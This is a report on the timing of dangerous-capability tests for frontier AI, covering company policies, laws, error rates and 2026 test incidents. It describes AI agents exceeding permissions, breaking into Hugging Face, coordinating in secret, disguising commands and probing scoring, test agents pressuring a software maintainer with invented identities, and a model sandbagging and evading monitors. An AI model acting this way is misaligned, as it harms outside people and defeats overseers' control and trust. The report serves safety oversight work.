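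A bottleneck assessment at this point can delay internal use by up to a couple of weeks. Until it is finished, the company can limit access to the few teams that need the model, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for models that have made a large jump. This disrupts work less than a full hold, and some staff can keep improving the model during testing.

### Before release

The most thorough tests should come just before release, because release makes misuse by the public possible. Testers should give the finished model good tools, large token budgets and many attempts, and fine-tune a version for the task if attackers could do the same. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort to the resources a realistic adversary would have. It also warns that tests of a single model miss attackers who combine several, such as by using one for ideas and another for practical details.

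An attacker may be able to spend much more on one task than a developer spends on each of several hundred test tasks. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that using 100 times more computation to run a model improves it as much as using 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. A developer that tests only with ordinary budgets may therefore miss a gain that would otherwise require far more training.

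For biology, experts can probe the model and judge whether its advice would work, but they may overlook what novices would misunderstand. Uplift studies measure the model's effect on novices directly, by comparing those who have it with those who don't, but they need many participants. If 10% of novices succeed without the model, a study needs about 62 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 200 per group to detect a rise to 20%. A small study that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a doubling of the success rate.

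Uplift studies can also overstate the danger. The organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to arrange alone. The safe task used in place of the dangerous one may be easier or harder than the real task.

If a study's recruitment and laboratory work take months, the developer has to start before the final model is ready. It can run the study on a nearly finished version, then use automated tests to check that later training hasn't added much capability. The Frontier Model Forum says developers are exploring this approach but that it isn't yet reliable, so they have to make cautious assumptions about later changes. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts testing an earlier version only with a sufficient safety buffer, which has to be very large if post-training adds a lot of capability.

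Alternatively, the company can install safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible test result and finish testing during a limited release to trusted partners. This works for misuse by people with few resources, because the company can exclude them, but not for published weights, because the company can't recall them.

### After release

After release, a model can become more dangerous without further training. Users build software around it, find better prompts and share them, and the price of running it may fall. The Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation often improves quickly after release, so within months people may bring out abilities that testers couldn't. It suggests treating a test result as valid for a limited time.

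A developer can decide in advance what will trigger a new test:

- The company plans to add a tool, a larger token budget or access to fine-tuning.
- It updates the model, or a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change.
- A user or outside researcher demonstrates an ability that the tests missed.
- A new technique raises the scores of this model or a similar one.
- Three months have passed, the interval that *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests when there is no better guide.

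The retest can start with the automated tests, which take days and have earlier results for comparison. If scores have risen, or a user has found a new ability, the developer should also repeat the relevant expert tests. Rerunning only the automated tests after a user's discovery makes little sense, since they have already missed that ability.

Users who report a dangerous capability may exaggerate what the model did or present information that was freely available, so the developer should try to reproduce the result. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because successful criminals don't publish their methods.

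A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond by removing a tool, restricting some accounts or withdrawing the model. Once it has published the weights, it can only warn potential targets, help them prepare and be more careful with the next release.

### The first and last useful tests

In the table, the "last useful test" is the last one whose result could still prevent the harm. The developer has to start it early enough to leave time to run the test and add any safeguards that a positive result would require.

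| Hazard | Earliest useful test | Last useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a dangerous model | Forecasts before training, then fine-tuned copies of pretraining checkpoints | Before the company stores a checkpoint worth stealing on systems that a capable thief could enter |
| Escape or attacks by the model itself | The first checkpoints that can use tools | Before the model gets network access or powerful tools, even for training or testing |
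| Sabotage and deception | During fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while written reasoning may still reveal them | Before internal deployment |
| AI research that outpaces human control | During reinforcement learning | Before staff use the model for AI research |
| Cyberattacks by customers | Late in post-training, on a version without refusals | Before any customer who might misuse the model gets access |
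| Help for novices with biological weapons | Late in post-training, with human studies on a nearly finished version | Before wide release |
| Misuse of published weights | Late in post-training, with fine-tuning for the dangerous task | Before publication |
| Abilities that come from new tools or updates | While the company is developing the change | Before the change reaches users |
| Abilities that users discover | As soon as someone reports one | While the company can still restrict access |

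## When company policies and laws require tests

Most rules on dangerous-capability testing set a date for publishing or reviewing an assessment and let the developer decide when to run the tests it relies on. Earlier company policies were more specific. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that they set the timing and frequency of tests, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The companies have since dropped most of the numbers from those timetables, and governments have begun to set deadlines.

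### Anthropic: from testing intervals to regular reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required a full round of tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold, or after three months of post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the size of a training run with the efficiency of its methods, so three times the computation used three times as efficiently counts as a ninefold rise. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous one. If the tests could establish that buffer, a developer that tested after every fourfold rise would still have a factor of 1.5 to spare.

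Anthropic admitted after a year that it had not fully kept to these rules. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

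The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the fixed buffer because the science was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about its size. The company now had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, rather than rely on tests specified in advance.

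Doubling the interval was worthwhile only if the tests improved enough to make up for the longer wait. By the earlier formula for the average delay, a six-monthly test with a sensitivity of 0.90 catches a dangerous model sooner than a three-monthly test only if the three-monthly test's sensitivity is below about 0.58. If the three-monthly test catches more than two-thirds of dangerous models, even a perfect six-monthly test is slower on average. These figures assume that errors are independent from one test to the next. In practice, poor elicitation tends to miss the same abilities every time, which favours fewer and better tests. Anthropic published no sensitivity for either schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether the change led to faster detection.

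*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* called Anthropic's fourfold trigger "potentially unsafe" because something might change the risk over a threefold rise in compute or less. It pointed out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold rise. OpenAI's first framework required tests at least every time effective compute doubled, as *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* records. For a run that ends at 16 times the starting compute, that means four rounds of tests instead of the two that Anthropic's trigger requires. A reliable sixfold buffer would have resolved this concern, but Anthropic's tests could not provide one.

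Showing that a model was below a threshold also became harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling out that level of capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

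Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It can also choose to pause at other times.

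Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has three timing rules:

- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report "every 3-6 months", covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. The information can be up to 30 days old.
- When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of that model.
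- It publishes an analysis "within 30 days of determining" that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research.

The last rule covers internal deployment, but its deadline is counted from when Anthropic reaches a conclusion. Suppose the company tests a model four weeks after its staff begin using it and takes another two weeks to judge the results. The analysis could then appear more than ten weeks into internal use and still be on time. The policy makes a company officer responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments, but it sets no testing interval for those approvals.

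Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and to stay applicable for several months. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can do this well for the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on that risk even over months, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify.

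In November 2026 Anthropic added a waiting period that doesn't depend on any test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several voluntary steps by Anthropic, which Amodei leads, and *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes the one about timing. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. By the Frontier Model Forum's estimates, two weeks is enough for automated comparisons and many tests of particular skills, but too short for a laboratory study with novices. A fixed wait also covers dangerous models that a test would miss. However, this one restricts only one use of the model, and Anthropic can end it without a clean test result.

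### OpenAI: levels, training runs and stages

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets no testing interval. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not already address. That includes every frontier model planned for external release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI can also assess a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest the model could cause severe harm before release.

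OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A trigger based on training compute would miss many of those improvements. The new wording has a different weakness, because OpenAI doesn't say how likely something must be to count as "plausible". The framework covers smaller updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate a larger one) if their capability rises unexpectedly, but someone has to run at least a quick test to notice the rise.

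The required response depends on both the level and the hazard:

| Hazard | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
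| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

A High rating in cybersecurity therefore restricts internal use, while a High rating in biology mainly restricts release. These restrictions match the stages at which the hazards arise. For the Critical threshold, the developer needs the test result early enough to interrupt training, so testing just before release is too late.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was preparing a new version. OpenAI rated Astra Critical 13 days later.

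That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but it accepts that AI cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

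*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the team that wrote the case prepares a dissenting report, looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case. In late September the company was still putting these guidelines into practice.

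The veto applies the any-positive rule to people, since one leader's objection is enough to stop a run. Suppose each of three leaders recognises 70% of unsafe runs and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. If their errors were independent, together they would stop 97% of unsafe runs and 27% of safe ones. In practice all three read the same safety case, so they may miss the same flaw. The dissenting report should make this less likely if its author does more than reread the training team's evidence.

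OpenAI's three-stage scheme of November 2026 also has gates. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real coding work to see how the new model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the alerts raised during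 internal use.

This requires checks before internal deployment for a wider range of models than the 2025 framework did. The tests that 日本時事新聞 describes for those checks measure how a model behaves, so OpenAI still needs to test what a model could do to tell whether it is approaching Critical.

### Google DeepMind: alert thresholds

Google DeepMind also began with numerical intervals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version has neither interval. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and later versions of the model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

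Between those assessments, Google DeepMind regularly tests its most powerful models against alert thresholds set below its Critical Capability Levels. If progress is fast, it can lower those thresholds and test more often. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the framework quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the response plan. The company's AGI Safety Council is one such body.

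Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. The 2025 version of its framework extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the more advanced levels for AI research. When the first mandatory review happens therefore depends on the hazard, as it does under OpenAI's rules. This flexibility lets the company respond to a sudden jump in capability, but outsiders cannot tell when a test is overdue.

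### Europe and the American states

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal schedule for testing. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The duties it covers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Signatories must complete a full assessment of the most serious risks before they put a covered model on the European market. They also run lighter tests at "trigger points" along the way. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used when the model runs, or the tools a model has.

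That list includes most of the units a developer might use to space its tests, but the code leaves the choice of units and intervals to the company. For the most capable models, a company must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update its reports on those models, and revises a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

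The code sets no separate deadline for internal use. Its firmest deadline is when a model goes on the market, so tests before internal deployment depend on the trigger points a company chooses.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Large developers (with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and how they review those assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

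The quarterly reporting duty doesn't by itself require new tests each quarter. A developer has to send a summary of any assessments it has made, and it can propose a different schedule. But California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework, so a company that writes a testing interval into its framework is legally bound by it. This gives companies a reason to write something vaguer.

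Companies may also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so it could miss a date under its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily breaking California law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU rules. It applies OpenAI's risk assessments to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight.

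New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text is modelled largely on California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An incident report can show that a test missed something, but only after the model has caused a problem.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own policy, but the review covers only procedure. Auditors who check only dates and documents can confirm that a developer ran a test on time, but not that the test would have caught a dangerous model.

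Amodei wants legislation to go further by requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedding outside evaluators in companies, and limiting the speed of AI development.

### Deadlines without error rates

None of these policies or laws sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false-positive rate. OpenAI comes nearest by aiming for tests with "high precision and high recall", but it gives no figure for either. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision for positive predictive value. When dangerous models are rare, a test can have high recall but low precision. At a base rate of 2%, the screening test in the worked example has a recall of 90% and a precision of 15.5%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

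Meeting a testing deadline shows little about how much protection the tests provide unless their error rate is known. Tests run every six months meet the same deadline whether their sensitivity is 0.90 or 0.50, but by the earlier formula, a dangerous model goes unnoticed for 3.7 months on average in the first case and nine months in the second.

Regulators would struggle to set a credible minimum sensitivity today, since a developer would have to find all 29 of 29 planted abilities to show a sensitivity of at least 0.90 at the usual confidence level. Regulators could more easily require developers to publish how many planted abilities their testers looked for and how many they found.

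| Rule | Trigger | Stage | Required action | Error rate stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months of post-training gains (six from October 2024) | Training and later improvement | Full round of tests | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months since the last report | Internal use and after release | Publish a Risk Report | No |
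| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Release of a significantly more capable model | Release | Publish an analysis | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Conclusion that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | Internal use | Publish an analysis within 30 days | No |
| OpenAI, High | Model reaches the threshold | Mainly before release; before large-scale internal use for cybersecurity | Add safeguards and security that match the hazard | No figure |
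| OpenAI, Critical | Model reaches the threshold, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Development | Add safeguards, or halt until they are specified | No figure |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | Start or continuation of a frontier reinforcement learning run | Post-training | Write a safety case and get senior leaders' approval | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First external deployment, or a material improvement | Before release; before large-scale internal use for advanced AI research levels | Assess risk; review a safety case at critical levels | No |
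| EU Code of Practice | Entry to the EU market, trigger points chosen by the company, or six months | Development, release and after release | Full assessment, lighter tests and updated reports | No |
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Release, or three months (or another reasonable schedule) | Release and internal use | Publish a report; send the state a summary of internal risk assessments | No |
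| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | When an incident occurs | Report within 72 hours; keep a published safety framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Each year, from 2028 | Company-wide | Independent audit | No |

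## What happened in 2026 when tests ran during development

OpenAI's work on Astra shows what a positive test result can change when it comes during development instead of just before release. Two other cases from the same summer, one at OpenAI and one at the UK institute AISI, show that tests can themselves cause harm.

### Astra: from an early warning to release

OpenAI tested Astra's hacking skills in early August 2026, while still developing the model. On 7 August it announced it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

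OpenAI acted on this result without waiting for a firm finding. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

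The confirmatory work was finished by 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included the test material. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and built working attacks. These later results were a real check on the first because leaked answers could not easily explain them. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

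OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September. In the worked example, a confirmed positive keeps a model on hold, but OpenAI had used the hold to build safeguards and judged them strong enough for release. Preparing safeguards while the confirmatory tests run shortens the hold if the result is positive but wastes some effort if it is negative.

If OpenAI had tested only shortly before release, Astra could have spent those four weeks under weaker controls. This was already a concern because on 19 July a different internal model from the same family had gained administrator access to an OpenAI system, using material that other agents had left behind.

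The rule from the worked example supports an early restriction, because a positive screen justifies a hold before internal use even at a base rate of 2%. Astra's base rate was probably much higher, because OpenAI's models had already reached High in February. At a base rate of 50%, the rule would have required restrictions regardless of the test result.

It is hard to say how much time or money OpenAI lost because of the hold. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, but that was because of the break-in at Hugging Face described below. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. OpenAI gave no estimate of its losses, and it had not announced a release date against which outsiders could measure the delay.

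Customers faced some of the drawbacks too. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, so many people who defend computer systems had to wait for them.

The case provides very little evidence about error rates. Catching one dangerous model out of one is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 3% to 100%, and the case provides no evidence about specificity. OpenAI also made both the first and final judgements. If its screening tests had missed an earlier Critical model, OpenAI would not have announced it, and the miss would not have been counted.

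Tests of Astra's behaviour gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. On 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will later install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tasks differed, so both findings may be right, but either one alone would have been misleading.

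The screening tests for Astra's successors will have to be harder. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on several models. The company switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other, but found ways to do both. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

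METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

A gate before release would not have prevented this, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A gate before internal deployment might not have helped either, because the harm came from running the kind of test such a gate relies on.

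OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other during training and reached the internet | A team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
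| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service that they had already taken over | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter controls |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | The company had just resumed its cyber tests and did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | The company did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

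The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after the June alert, and OpenAI took another eight days to detect what they were doing. The test intervals calculated earlier were weeks or months long, but this break-in began four days after testing resumed. No realistic testing interval would have caught it in time, so staff needed to watch the agents continuously.

Reviewers dismissed the June alert, which was a true positive. Dismissing a real warning does the same damage whether reviewers are tired of false alarms or don't recognise a new kind of problem.

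Better elicitation can make a test both more sensitive and more dangerous. Large reasoning budgets and missing safeguards help testers see what a model can do, but they also made this test more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI also found afterwards that the tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

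The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks, unlike a large token budget, don't make a test more sensitive, so removing them is a clear gain.

OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions to copy. METR concluded that they were looking more for information about how the scoring worked. They could already produce the required answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. On either account, the agents attacked another company without improving their scores. METR's investigators studied mainly the week of 7–13 July and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

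The incident also suggests that a test that keeps agents apart will underestimate what a group can do. Testers normally treat each agent's attempt as independent, but these agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to its definition of Critical. Yet it rated no model Critical until Astra, possibly because the group had met that definition but no single agent would have.

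The test's records were also partly in doubt. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found small-scale falsification, in which agents disguised one command as another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

In the weeks after the attack, two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

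### The UK institute's incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them across 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases people's caution prevented it, rather than any technical barrier.

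AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI says this trade-off had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible without going beyond its intended scope, but agents broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions too.

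Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 harmful actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Harmful actions were therefore not rare for Mythos 5. If each of its runs independently carried a 21% risk, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 37% in two runs and 90% in ten. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Still, a tester could not have made this evaluation safe by running it only a few times.

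AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it, since nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute had promised to make before resuming those tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made these changes and could resume most testing. The pause lasted about two months and covered all of OpenAI's hold on Astra. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

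### Preparing containment before the test

The worked example has so far assumed that tests do no harm. A screen before internal use prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.18 units and costs 0.11 units, including false alarms, for a net gain of 0.07. Suppose that testing a dangerous model has a probability g of causing an incident that loses 10 units. The test then adds an expected loss of

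0.02 × g × 10 = 0.2g

The net gain disappears when g reaches 35%. Most of what AISI's agents did would be a loss of much less than 10 units, but the break-in at Hugging Face might not be. Containment makes the test worth running again by reducing g or limiting the damage.

A developer therefore needs a gate before the test as well as after it. Nobody knows before the test how capable the model is, so the containment has to be strong enough for a model that turns out to be well above the danger threshold. AISI (2026), the institute's later study of the incident, says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

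Containment can also fail in small ways. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its research platform. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite AISI's countermeasures. A month earlier, AISI had published SandboxEscapeBench, which safely measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. A developer can run this kind of test before running tests that need real tools or network access.

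Developers should run the most permissive tests last, after showing that their monitoring works and that every task has a legitimate solution. They should repeat these checks for each new generation of models, because AISI's and OpenAI's arrangements had suited earlier models but failed with more capable ones.

The developer should also decide beforehand who can stop a test and what must be true before it restarts. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after it discovered agents had taken over an internal service. It had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but its incident leaders did not yet understand that the agents had been cooperating. By the next day the agents had found new weaknesses and were cooperating again. AISI paused for much longer and tied the restart to changes in how it ran the tests. Two cases can't show how long a pause should be, but closing the route an agent used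 is a weak reason to restart if nobody has explained why the agent was looking for one.

### OpenAI's monitoring cascade

Before the July incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. The system OpenAI described on 18 August covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

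It works much like a screening test followed by confirmatory tests:

1. Cheap detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. When a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Each further level of investigation uses more computation.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system first surfacing the activity.
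4. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI has not published error rates for these stages, but an example with invented rates shows why the order matters. Suppose 10 of 100,000 agent runs involve a serious breach. The detectors catch 95% of the breaches and wrongly flag 2% of harmless runs, so the investigators have to examine about 2,010 runs instead of 100,000. If the investigators recognise 90% of the real breaches and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, the system pages staff about 29 times, about 9 of them for real breaches. Without the investigators, only about 1 alert in 200 would be real, and staff would probably stop taking alerts seriously.

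The last step is the opposite of what OpenAI's staff did in June, when they let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is itself a reason to pause. Comparing expected losses supports this, because pausing one run usually loses very little. If a needless pause loses 0.01 units and a real breach loses 10, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 0.1%.

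OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights), though this varies a lot between jobs. That would add modestly to the cost of a testing schedule. In the earlier example of repeated screening and confirmatory tests, raising the cost of both by 20% would lengthen the best interval, about three and a half months, by only about ten days. The overhead matters more in training, where a company uses far more computation than in testing.

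OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour. An earlier page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

The 30-minute limits don't help when the first detectors miss something, because the time only starts counting once a detector flags it. Later stages may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Detectors that read internal activity may still work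 when the written reasoning looks innocent, but OpenAI has not said how often they do.

Agents can also attack the monitoring. The secrets they could read on OpenAI's systems in July included credentials for its security monitoring tool, Axios reports. A developer therefore has to keep its monitors and its means of stopping a test out of reach of the models it is testing.

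## Whether staged testing beats one final gate

A developer can put most of its testing effort into one gate just before release, or spread it over several gates from pretraining onwards. Until recently, outside evaluators often got access only to the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release.

### The case for stages

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that an AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, through theft, sabotage, escape or secret misuse by employees. It says a single gate before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and children's toys. METR compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security applies long before anyone uses the results. It wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use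 at the latest.

METR also points out that some steps are harder to reverse than others. A company can end internal use or withdraw a model from customers, which stops the risks from that use. But stopping a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the company still has the model's files.

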